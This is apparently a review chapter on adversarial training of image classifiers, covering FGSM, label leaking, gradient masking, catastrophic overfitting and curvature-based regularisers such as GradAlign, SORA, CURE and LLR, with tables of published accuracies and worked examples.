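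The 17.9% figure comes from the same attack that the network had trained on. For most digits, the network had learned to correctly classify the one point within the budget that this attack picks, but that is little evidence about the other points. A many-step attack could have found errors that a single step missed.

One of the original results was an early sign of this. FGSM examples made for a normally trained network fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made with the adversarially trained network's own gradient. An attacker without access to that gradient therefore did better than one with it, which Athalye and colleagues later listed as a sign of masking. The gap is small, but larger than random variation in a sample of 10,000 test digits would usually produce.

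### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied one-step training to Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet. After FGSM training, the network was more accurate on images that FGSM had altered with a budget of 8/255 (88.7%) than on unaltered images (76.6%).

They called the effect *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the change it makes contains information about that label. With two classes and a linear score, for example, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every image of one class and the negative of that pattern to every image of the other. A network that detects the pattern can output the correct label without using the rest of the image. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the correct label but misclassifies the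 corresponding one made without it.

Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the 2014 maxout network and found that it leaked at most 79 of 10,000 labels, too few to notice at the time.

To avoid the leak, they switched to a one-step attack that does not need the correct label because it moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives accuracies at a budget of 8/255 after training on this attack.

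| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Removing the leak made the test fairer. One-step training still made the network almost as accurate under the one-step attack as on unaltered images, but it gave the network essentially no protection against many-step attacks.

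Leaked labels may not fully explain why some attacks raise a model's accuracy. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the attack did not use the correct label. The paper compares the loss gradient at each image with the gradient at its one-step adversarial version and finds that, for some small perturbation budgets, the two are slightly negatively correlated. In that case, a step that initially increases the loss can end up lowering it.

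Suppose, as a made-up example, that the margin along the FGSM direction is 1 − 6t + 6t², with t = 0 at the original image and t = 1 at the full budget. The tangent plane at the original image gives a margin of −5 at the end of the step. The true margin there is 1, the same as at the start, so FGSM fails and the ratio r of actual to predicted drop is zero. Halfway along, the margin is −0.5, and the network misclassifies the image. The slope is −6 at the start and 6 at the end.

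### A solution that weakens the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the one-step training loss in two very different ways. It can have a low loss everywhere within the budget, which is what the trainer intends. Or it can be a network on which the attack works badly:

$$J(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

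They call this solution *degenerate*. The training loss cannot distinguish it from real robustness, because it includes only the left side of the inequality.

Each weight update only lowers the loss at the current adversarial examples, and does not directly optimize for a weaker attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient does not include how the next FGSM step will change when the weights change. One way to lower the loss at the current adversarial examples is to make it nonlinear between those points and the original images.

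Tramèr and colleagues tested for the degenerate solution by comparing an ordinary Inception v3 network with the version Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples. They attacked 1,000 test images with a budget of 16/256, using an iterative attack to estimate the highest loss within the budget.

| Average over test images | Ordinary network | One-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one step, relative to the highest loss found | 19% | 7% |
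| Cosine between one-step and many-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

One-step training had made the linear approximation worse. A vanishing gradient was not the reason, because the trained network had the longer gradient.

The figures for the ordinary network are also low. On a two-class classifier with a linear score, both attacks would end at the same point, so the first two rows would be 100% and 1, even though the loss is curved. With 1,000 classes the comparison is less exact, because the gradient can change direction as the class probabilities change, but 0.13 is still far below 1. One step still fooled the ordinary network on 69.6% of images, which supports claim 3 at a budget where claim 2 looks doubtful.

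The trained network had not simply learned to recognise adversarial changes, because one-step examples made for it were also weaker against other networks. They fooled Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for examples made for the ordinary network. Examples made for Inception v4 fooled the trained network on 36.3% of images, while the attack that used the trained network's own gradient fooled it on only 26.6%.

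### A random step before the gradient step

Plots of the trained network's loss showed sharp curvature close to the original images. Tramèr and colleagues therefore moved each image a short distance at random before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad \tilde{x} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} J(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here z is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and α is smaller than ε. The attack still computes only one gradient, and it uses part of the budget ε on a random change. The ImageNet experiments used the variant that moves towards the least likely class, with α set to ε/2. The table gives error rates.

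| Attack | Ordinary network | One-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of ε | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step of ε/2, then gradient step of ε/2 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps of ε/2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the one-step-trained network, the random first step led to more errors than a first step along the gradient at the original image, but the gradient was useful again half the perturbation budget away. In the same test on another network, Inception-ResNet v2, the gradient step led to slightly more errors than the random one, 41.6% against 37.5%, so training does not always distort the loss this badly.

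Claim 3 therefore fails on this network at the original image, but one gradient computed nearby is usually enough to fool the network. The distortion protected it mainly against attacks that start exactly at the original image, as the training attack did.

In their test, a convolutional network trained on MNIST with the random-start attack reached over 90% accuracy on random-start examples but still only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

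Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, *ensemble adversarial training*, takes some of the adversarial examples from other, already trained networks. The network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own gradient. The worst error rate on examples transferred from networks that had played no part in training fell from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception-ResNet v2. The linear approximation also partly recovered. For the better of two Inception v3 versions, the loss after one step returned to 18% of the highest loss found, close to the ordinary network's 19%. But the networks were still not robust, because an attacker with full access who used the random-start or many-step attack fooled them about as often as before.

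### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because it is cheap. PGD training repeats its attack for every batch of images and can cost several times as much. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a different random start could make one-step training competitive. They draw a starting change η uniformly from the whole budget, take a full FGSM step from there and project the result back:

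$$\delta = \Pi\Big(\eta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

In a comparison with the 2017 attack on MNIST, the uniform start brought the larger improvement. A full-length step did not help on its own, but combining the two gave much more consistent results over repeated training runs.

They also identified the failure now called *catastrophic overfitting*. Partway through one-step training, accuracy under many-step attacks suddenly falls close to zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises. The gap is between two attacks on the same images, rather than between training and test images as in ordinary overfitting, so a trainer who monitors only the one-step attack won't notice the failure.

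Random starts only postpone the problem. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) found that the method worked only with certain step sizes, depended on the network's architecture and often produced networks with masked gradients. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found the same collapse with random starts and in "free" adversarial training, which uses one gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update. Stopping training before the collapse avoids it but leaves the network undertrained.

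Whether FGSM training collapses can depend on the size of the perturbation budget. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, list results for ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. At 2/255, plain FGSM training gave 38.2% accuracy under PGD, slightly more than the 36.9% with a random start. At 6/255, accuracy fell to 0.08% with plain FGSM training but was still 16.5% with a random start. These results are what we would expect if the linear approximation holds well enough to keep the training attack useful at 2/255 but not at 6/255.

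### Penalising changes in the gradient

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to the gradient's changing direction within the budget. They measure this by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby, and their method, GradAlign, adds the average mismatch to the training loss as a penalty:

$$\Omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x J(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

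The change η is again drawn uniformly from the budget. The penalty is one minus the average gradient cosine, so the curvature that the loss function adds to a linear two-class score does not increase the penalty.

GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting in their experiments and narrowed the gap to PGD training. Its drawback is the extra computation. The penalty itself contains gradients, so lowering it requires differentiating through them, which is called *double backpropagation*.

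They also showed that the collapse can happen even in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, and that even a single filter can make the network strongly nonlinear near its inputs. Suppose, for example, that a filter subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, passes the difference through a ReLU and adds up the results. In an evenly coloured part of an image, every difference is zero, so every ReLU is exactly at the point where it switches. A little random noise turns on about half of the ReLUs, and a different draw of noise turns on a different half. The filter's gradients at two noisy copies of the image are then at right angles on average, and if the filter has a large weight, its gradient dominates the gradient of the whole network.

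Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) proposed ELLE, a penalty that takes less computation. It picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, then penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by linear interpolation between the losses at the first two. It only requires evaluating the loss, so it avoids double backpropagation. Unlike GradAlign, it also penalises changes in the gradient's length.

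Neither penalty reaches the accuracy of the best many-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduces results from a benchmark that trained models with many methods under one protocol on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign averaged 48.0%, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with averaged weights. ELLE averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points between runs. This spread suggests that at least one run collapsed under the benchmark's settings.

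### The collapse, batch by batch

Most studies recorded accuracy once per epoch, and those measurements show no consistent warning before the collapse. In Pan's run, PGD accuracy on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Pan then retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The table compares the last copy saved before the collapse with the next one.

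| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The network kept the same architecture and ReLU units during those 100 batches, while a single gradient step went from pointing nearly the same way as PGD to pointing at right angles to it. This counts against the argument for claim 2 that Goodfellow and colleagues based on network design. Near-linear components allow a network to be nearly linear over the length of an attack, but whether it is depends on the weights. The result also counts against claim 5, since the network became less linear and less robust at the same time.

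In runs recorded every 50 batches, however, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD accuracy dropped only after that. About 16% of the previously robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to have had small margins while the network was still healthy.

Weak attacks did not reveal the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was fooling the network on most images.

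### Three accounts of the cause

Pan attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. During training, he kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse, with 44–46% accuracy under PGD. He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the attack at each point. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, while PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value. The collapsed network's training loss was no lower than that of the averaged network. On this account, the training loss does not pull the weights back, so noise in the updates can carry them out of the robust region.

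This fits well with the degenerate solution, since it shows that the training loss barely differs between the two kinds of network. But it is a better explanation of why training does not recover than of why it fails in the first place. Pan's informal argument assumes that the drift has no persistent direction. He says this assumption does not hold for plain FGSM training, whose collapse he recorded in detail and in which something consistently pushes the weights the wrong way.

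Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, point to the fixed step size. They took a network that had collapsed after training at 8/255 and measured its accuracy under FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, and it was similarly uneven for steps in the opposite direction. They call this *epsilon overfitting*. The decision boundary wraps around the original image and the usual adversarial example, leaving a misclassified region between them, much as in the made-up margin 1 − 6t + 6t². Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found in 2016 that networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget, and they recommended drawing a random budget for each image.

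Varying the step makes such a gap hard to maintain. With the made-up margin, a step length drawn evenly between zero and the full budget would land in the misclassified stretch 58% of the time, and training would then correct the error. SORA goes further and adapts the step to the loss surface. It tracks a running average v of

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}$$

where g is the gradient at the start of the step and g′ the gradient at the end. This is the slope along the FGSM direction at the end of the step, divided by the slope at the start, so it equals 1 for a linear loss. The largest allowed step is proportional to 1/(1 − v), up to a cap. If v falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the step limit becomes five times smaller, unless the cap was already holding it down. Both gradients are by-products of ordinary one-step training, so the adjustment costs almost nothing. Teymourian and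 colleagues report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse with one set of settings for all datasets and architectures.

Mehouachi and Jabari blame gradients that are concentrated on a few pixels. They measure concentration with a *participation ratio*, which estimates how many of the d pixel values contribute substantially to the gradient g:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\lVert g \rVert_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$$

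Here θ is the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step. If the gradient is nonzero for only 300 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and those 300 entries are the same size, the participation ratio is 300 and the angle is about 72 degrees. If all 3,072 entries are nonzero and the same size, the angle is zero. In their experiments, the participation ratio dropped sharply as catastrophic overfitting began.

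Concentrating the gradient in a few pixels does not by itself weaken FGSM, because FGSM is the best max-norm attack on a linear loss however the gradient is distributed. It matters when the loss is curved, because FGSM still moves the other pixels by the full budget, and their small gradient entries may no longer be correct over that distance.

Part of the evidence for this account is that training with a 2-norm budget did not collapse. But in Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison, the 2-norm budget was 32/255, or about 0.13, while a max-norm step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a 2-norm of about 1.7. The stable method took steps about 14 times shorter, and that alone could explain its stability. Their remedy has the same problem, because lowering the exponent of the norm when the gradient becomes concentrated also shortens the step. The remedy did work, giving 19.8% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet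 at 6/255, compared with 16.5% for the random start.

These accounts are compatible. A fixed, long step lets a network do well at the attacked point but badly at points between the original input and the attacked one, and a concentrated gradient makes the step less reliable. If training can reach such a solution, the training loss does not push the weights away from it.

### Whether the loss of linearity causes the collapse

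The collapse consists partly of a loss of linearity. FGSM can fool almost any network that is both vulnerable and nearly linear, so a network that resists FGSM but fails under PGD must have lost its near-linearity on many images. This leaves open whether the loss of linearity comes first and causes the loss of robustness.

The timing is consistent with that. In Pan's finer recordings, the cosine fell well before PGD accuracy did. Teymourian and colleagues found that their own measure of gradient alignment began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. But accuracy changes only when an image crosses the boundary, while a cosine can change with smaller distortions. The alignment measures may therefore drop first because they are more sensitive to the same event.

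Interventions provide stronger evidence. GradAlign acts directly on the direction of the gradient, and the network stays robust to many-step attacks. Other remedies are harder to interpret because they do not target linearity alone. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) prevented the collapse in two ways. He suppressed "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss is lower than that of the original image, and he perturbed the weights during training to disrupt what he calls pseudo-robust shortcuts. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a planted response to a particular trigger pattern. The attack itself acts as the trigger, an effect similar to label leaking.

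Pan tested his account by resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best value. He used a one-step method with penalties for differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images. Two of four runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while all four runs with resets stayed robust and averaged 50.5%, although four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. Two other runs were identical up to epoch 18. The one that reset at the first abnormal epoch finished at 50.6%, and the one with a threshold of 10 points, which reset one epoch later, finished at 7.9%. For plain FGSM training, the resets gave only 38.3%, about the same as the averaged weights achieve without resets.

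A reset restores linearity and robustness together, so it cannot show which depends on the other. Ensemble adversarial training separates the two better, because it restored the one-step approximation almost to its ordinary level without making networks robust to strong attacks. A usable linear approximation is therefore not enough to make a network robust, but it matters in one-step training because it keeps the training attack effective.

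This suggests a feedback loop in which the loss of linearity is both a cause and a result of the failure. When the loss function stops being approximately linear, the one-step attack starts to produce harmless images. Training on those images is close to ordinary training, which would explain why accuracy on unaltered images rose during the collapse. According to Lin, training on abnormal examples also distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them.

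One of Pan's collapsed runs does not easily fit this explanation. The cosine between the one-step and PGD directions stayed at 0.85, and held-out accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed at 59%, but accuracy on test images was only 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the held-out distribution. However, the two PGD figures come from different numbers of steps as well as different images, and gradient masking may have weakened the ten-step attack. If so, the high cosine shows only that two weak attacks pointed in similar wrong directions. Running the same 50-step attack on both sets of images would help show which explanation is right.

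## Why robust networks are more linear near the data

Measured around each image, the loss of networks that withstand many-step attacks tends to be closer to a plane than the loss of ordinary networks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) conclude that linearity makes networks more robust. These later findings seem to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who in 2014 described neural networks as "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation".

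The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because a linear function can be steep, which makes a network vulnerable, or nearly flat, which protects it.

### Slope and curvature

A change to the image can lower the margin in two ways. The tangent plane may slope downwards, or the margin may fall below the tangent plane. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, combine the two in a bound on the change in the loss. The same bound holds for the margin. For every change δ within a max-norm budget of ε,

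$$|m(x+\delta) - m(x)| \;\le\; \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert_1 + E(\epsilon)$$

The first term, the slope term, is the largest change that the tangent plane predicts, and the second is the tangent error. If an image's margin exceeds their sum, no attack within the budget can fool the network, whether or not the attack uses gradients. Pal and Vidal use the 2-norm version of this condition with a tangent error of zero.

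Three made-up margins show how the terms differ. Each applies to an image of 1,000 pixels, with a budget of 0.01 per pixel and an original margin of 1. S is the sum of the changes to all pixels, which lies between −10 and 10. D is the sum of the changes in the left half minus the sum in the right half.

| Margin | Slope term | Tangent error | Margin after FGSM | Lowest margin within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
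| Steep and linear: 1 − 0.2S | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Flat and linear: 1 − 0.02S | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flat at the image but curved: 1 − 0.02S − 0.02D² | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | −1 |

Only the flat and linear margin is robust. One FGSM step makes the steep margin negative, as the linear explanation predicts. The curved margin shows gradient masking. It has the same gradient at the image as the flat one, and FGSM has the same effect on both, but raising every pixel in the left half and lowering every pixel in the right half makes the curved margin negative. PGD would rarely find this change, because from a random start it moves the two halves in opposite directions only if |D| already exceeds 0.5, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

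A network can exceed the bound without being vulnerable, because curvature can also protect it. For example, the margin 1 − 0.2S + 0.02S² has a slope term of 2 and a tangent error of 2, yet it never falls below 0.5 within the budget. Robust networks therefore don't have to be linear, even if many are.

As noted earlier, curvature matters less at small budgets. A small gradient is therefore better evidence of robustness there than at large ones.

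### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks already trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and trained them for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. Starting from trained networks let them isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. They then computed the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian, which measure curvature along 3,072 perpendicular directions in input space, and averaged them over 100 test images. The class scores of a ReLU network have zero curvature wherever curvature is defined, so they compared gradients at nearby points instead of using exact second derivatives.

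Only a few directions had large curvature, and the extra training greatly reduced this curvature. The class boundaries also became flatter and moved further from the images. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

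Before fine-tuning, FGSM caused 62% as many errors as 20-step PGD, and afterwards it caused 90% as many. Both figures include images that the network misclassified without an attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the robust network is harder to fool but a simple attack on it works almost as well as a complex one.

Not every robust network is this linear. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 but only 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 random starts, so FGSM caused about 41% as many errors. The perturbation budget is much larger here, and the digits are nearly black and white, so a network could gain robustness by thresholding pixels instead of responding to them linearly.

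Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived a relation between curvature and robustness, assuming that the loss is quadratic near the image. Let c be the increase in loss needed to cause a mistake, g the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, assumed to be positive. The shortest successful change r then satisfies

$$\lVert r \rVert_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g \rVert_2^2}} - 1\right)$$

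If c and the gradient's length are both 1, the guaranteed distance is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.25 when ν is 24. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. In their CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. For a given slope, less curvature means more robustness. But the formula also depends on the slope, so a steep loss has a nearby adversarial example even if it has no curvature.

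### Whether the scores or only the loss became more linear

These measurements are of the loss, which is curved even when the margin is exactly linear. In the earlier example, an attack lowers a linear margin from 5 to −5, and the loss ends up 4.9 above its tangent. If the margin's slope were a tenth as large, the same attack would lower the margin from 5 to 4, and the loss would end up about 0.005 above its tangent, an error about a thousand times smaller even though the margin is exactly linear in both cases.

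Adversarial training could therefore make the loss look more linear just by making the scores less steep. Some of the results suggest that the scores also became more linear. FGSM would be the best possible attack if the margin were linear, and FGSM came much closer to PGD after fine-tuning. The cosine of 0.90 also fits, because with two classes and a linear margin, all the curvature in the loss lies along the gradient and the cosine would be 1. Measuring the tangent error of the margin before and after fine-tuning would test this more directly.

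### Penalising curvature

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training them on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds the following penalty to the loss:

$$\big\lVert \nabla J(x + hz) - \nabla J(x) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. CURE penalises changes in the gradient only along this direction because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is greatest. It computes the FGSM direction but does not train the network to classify the altered image correctly.

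After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE, a wide ResNet kept 41.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The ordinary network kept 0%, and Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% for PGD training. The CURE network's accuracy was still 41.1% under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under the gradient-free attack SPSA, so there was little sign of gradient masking. Its curvature was also close to that of an adversarially trained network.

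This is good evidence that training against curvature can produce robustness. It is weaker evidence that linearity alone can, because the penalty applies to the loss rather than the scores. A network with steep but exactly linear scores would still have a nonzero penalty, and training could reduce it by making the scores less steep.

### Penalising the tangent error

Qin and colleagues first measured the tangent error of the loss in networks trained with different numbers of PGD steps on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with one or two steps had tangent errors of around 10, and their accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. With four or more steps, the error was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%, rising only from 45.9% at 4 steps to 46.1% at 16.

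Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) then penalises both terms of the bound:

$$J(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_*^\top \nabla J(x)\big|$$

Here γ is the tangent error of the loss, δ∗ is the change at which the search finds the largest error, and λ and μ are weights. Finding δ∗ requires a search much like PGD, but two steps can be enough. On CIFAR-10, two-step PGD training gave 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, while two-step training with only the γ penalty gave 44.5%. The penalty discourages the degenerate solution because bending the loss surface raises γ. But the search for δ∗ can still be too weak, and with only one step, accuracy was 1.6%.

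For the main comparison, Qin and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including TRADES, which explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. They replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it. The strongest attack in the table targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts. All attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | 20 sign steps | Strongest attack |
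|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.3% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 56.4% | 52.8% |

PGD training has the highest accuracy under the weaker attack, but LLR leads by 2 to 3 points under the strongest one. From the weaker attack to the strongest, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for PGD training and by 3.6 for LLR, so some gradient masking may remain in the PGD-trained network. CURE also lost some robustness under the stronger attack, but far from all of it.

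On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for PGD training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware, because LLR used 2 search steps and PGD training used 30. The ImageNet test covered only 1,000 images and left out the attack that targets every wrong class, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The true robust accuracies are probably lower.

LLR also works fairly well without the explicit slope penalty. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 49.4% on a slightly smaller CIFAR-10 network, and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues explain why the tangent error can do most of the work. For the usual training loss, they prove that

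$$\big|\delta^\top \nabla J(x)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\gamma + e)}{p}}$$

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Suppose that p is 0.9, γ is 0.1 and e is negligible. The slope term is then at most 0.47, and an attack can raise the loss from 0.11 to at most 0.68. The correct class still has a probability above one half, so the network still classifies the image correctly.

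Some loss functions have no such bound. Neither does the margin, because its tangent error is zero whenever the margin is linear, however steep it is. Under the usual loss, penalizing nonlinearity also limits the slope, so LLR's success doesn't show that more linear scores alone would make a network robust.

### Enlarging the linear regions

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) aimed for exact linearity. A ReLU network is a linear classifier within the linear region that contains an image, so it is easy to compute the distance d_B from the image to the edge of the region and the distance d_D from the image to the point where the region's linear classifier would change its prediction.

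No change shorter than both distances can fool the network. If d_D is the smaller of the two, it is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, because the network stays linear all the way there. In ordinary networks the regions are usually too small for the guarantee to be useful, so Croce and colleagues added a penalty that enlarges both distances:

$$\max\!\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_B}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\!\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_D}{\gamma_D}\Big)$$

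The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances, beyond which the penalty stops. During training, d_D counts as negative for misclassified images.

The next table gives error rates for small convolutional networks under max-norm attacks. "Found" is the share of images for which an attack or an exact search found an error. "Possible" also includes images that the researchers could not prove safe.

| Training | MNIST at 0.1, found | MNIST at 0.1, possible | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, found | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, possible |
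|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| PGD | 3.0% | 100% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| Region penalty | 6.0% | 6.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Region penalty and PGD | 3.6% | 3.6% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

The penalty made robustness much easier to prove, but its effect on robustness itself is less clear. On MNIST, attacks found fewer errors after PGD training alone than after any other method in the table, though Croce and colleagues could not prove any image safe. On CIFAR-10, the combined method reduced the errors that attacks found but raised the error on unaltered images from 27.0% to 35.4%.

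Croce and colleagues also removed the part of the penalty that enlarges the regions and kept the part that moves the class boundary away. In a small network trained on clothing images, this lowered the average provable distance from 0.50 to 0.31 but raised the average distance at which an attack succeeded from 0.85 to 1.30. The effect on attack distance was mixed in other networks, but the provable distance was always larger with the full penalty.

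In a few networks, the penalty made claim 2 literally true. One fully connected network for traffic signs was exactly linear between the image and the nearest adversarial example for 99.97% of test images, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. The figure was 0.20% for a similar network on MNIST and almost zero for every convolutional network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* had earlier used a less strict test, counting the linear pieces near images, and found fewer in most of the robustly trained networks.

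The exact distances can also be used to test attacks. On a traffic-sign network where Croce and colleagues knew nearly all of these distances, a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner produced a change at least 10% longer than necessary on 18.5% of the images.

### Linearity penalties in later training

Later work used low curvature for other purposes. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low-curvature activation functions largely mitigate robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines as adversarial training continues. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the tangent error and adjusts the step size to prevent catastrophic overfitting in faster training. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a network's curvature from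 limits on its layers. Lowering that limit during training can increase the distance over which the network is provably robust.

Qin and colleagues compared their method with the training methods of 2019, so the advantage they reported may not hold against the best current ones. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduced in 2026, GradAlign was less robust than PGD training with averaged weights. But GradAlign was added to one-step training, so the comparison doesn't show whether a linearity penalty would improve strong many-step training.

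### Simple near the data, complex between classes

A network can be nearly linear around each image and still need a complicated overall shape. Mądry and colleagues explain this with a drawing in which a straight line separates two classes of points. They then surround each point with a square that contains every change within the budget. A straight line can no longer separate the squares, so a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary.

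Three points are enough to show this. Suppose an image has two features, u and v, and the class "+" contains the points (0, 1) and (2, 1), while the class "−" contains only (1, 0.9). A linear classifier can separate the classes with a threshold at v = 0.95. But for any linear classifier that gets all three points right, a perturbation of size 0.05 can fool it on at least one of them, because (1, 0.9) is 0.1 below the midpoint of the other two.

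A network with four ReLU units can withstand a budget of 0.3:

$$s(u) = 1 - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-0.4) + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-0.6) + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-1.4) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-1.6)$$

The network predicts "+" when its score is positive. The score is 1 around the two "+" points and −1 around the "−" point. It is constant within 0.3 of every point, so the slope term and the tangent error are both zero there. The score changes only in two narrow bands between the classes, where the slope has magnitude 10. This network is more linear near the data than almost any trained network, but overall it is much less linear than the fragile classifier.

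Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point in 2014, writing that shallow linear models cannot both be constant near training points and give different outputs to different points, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) raises the more general possibility in its title.

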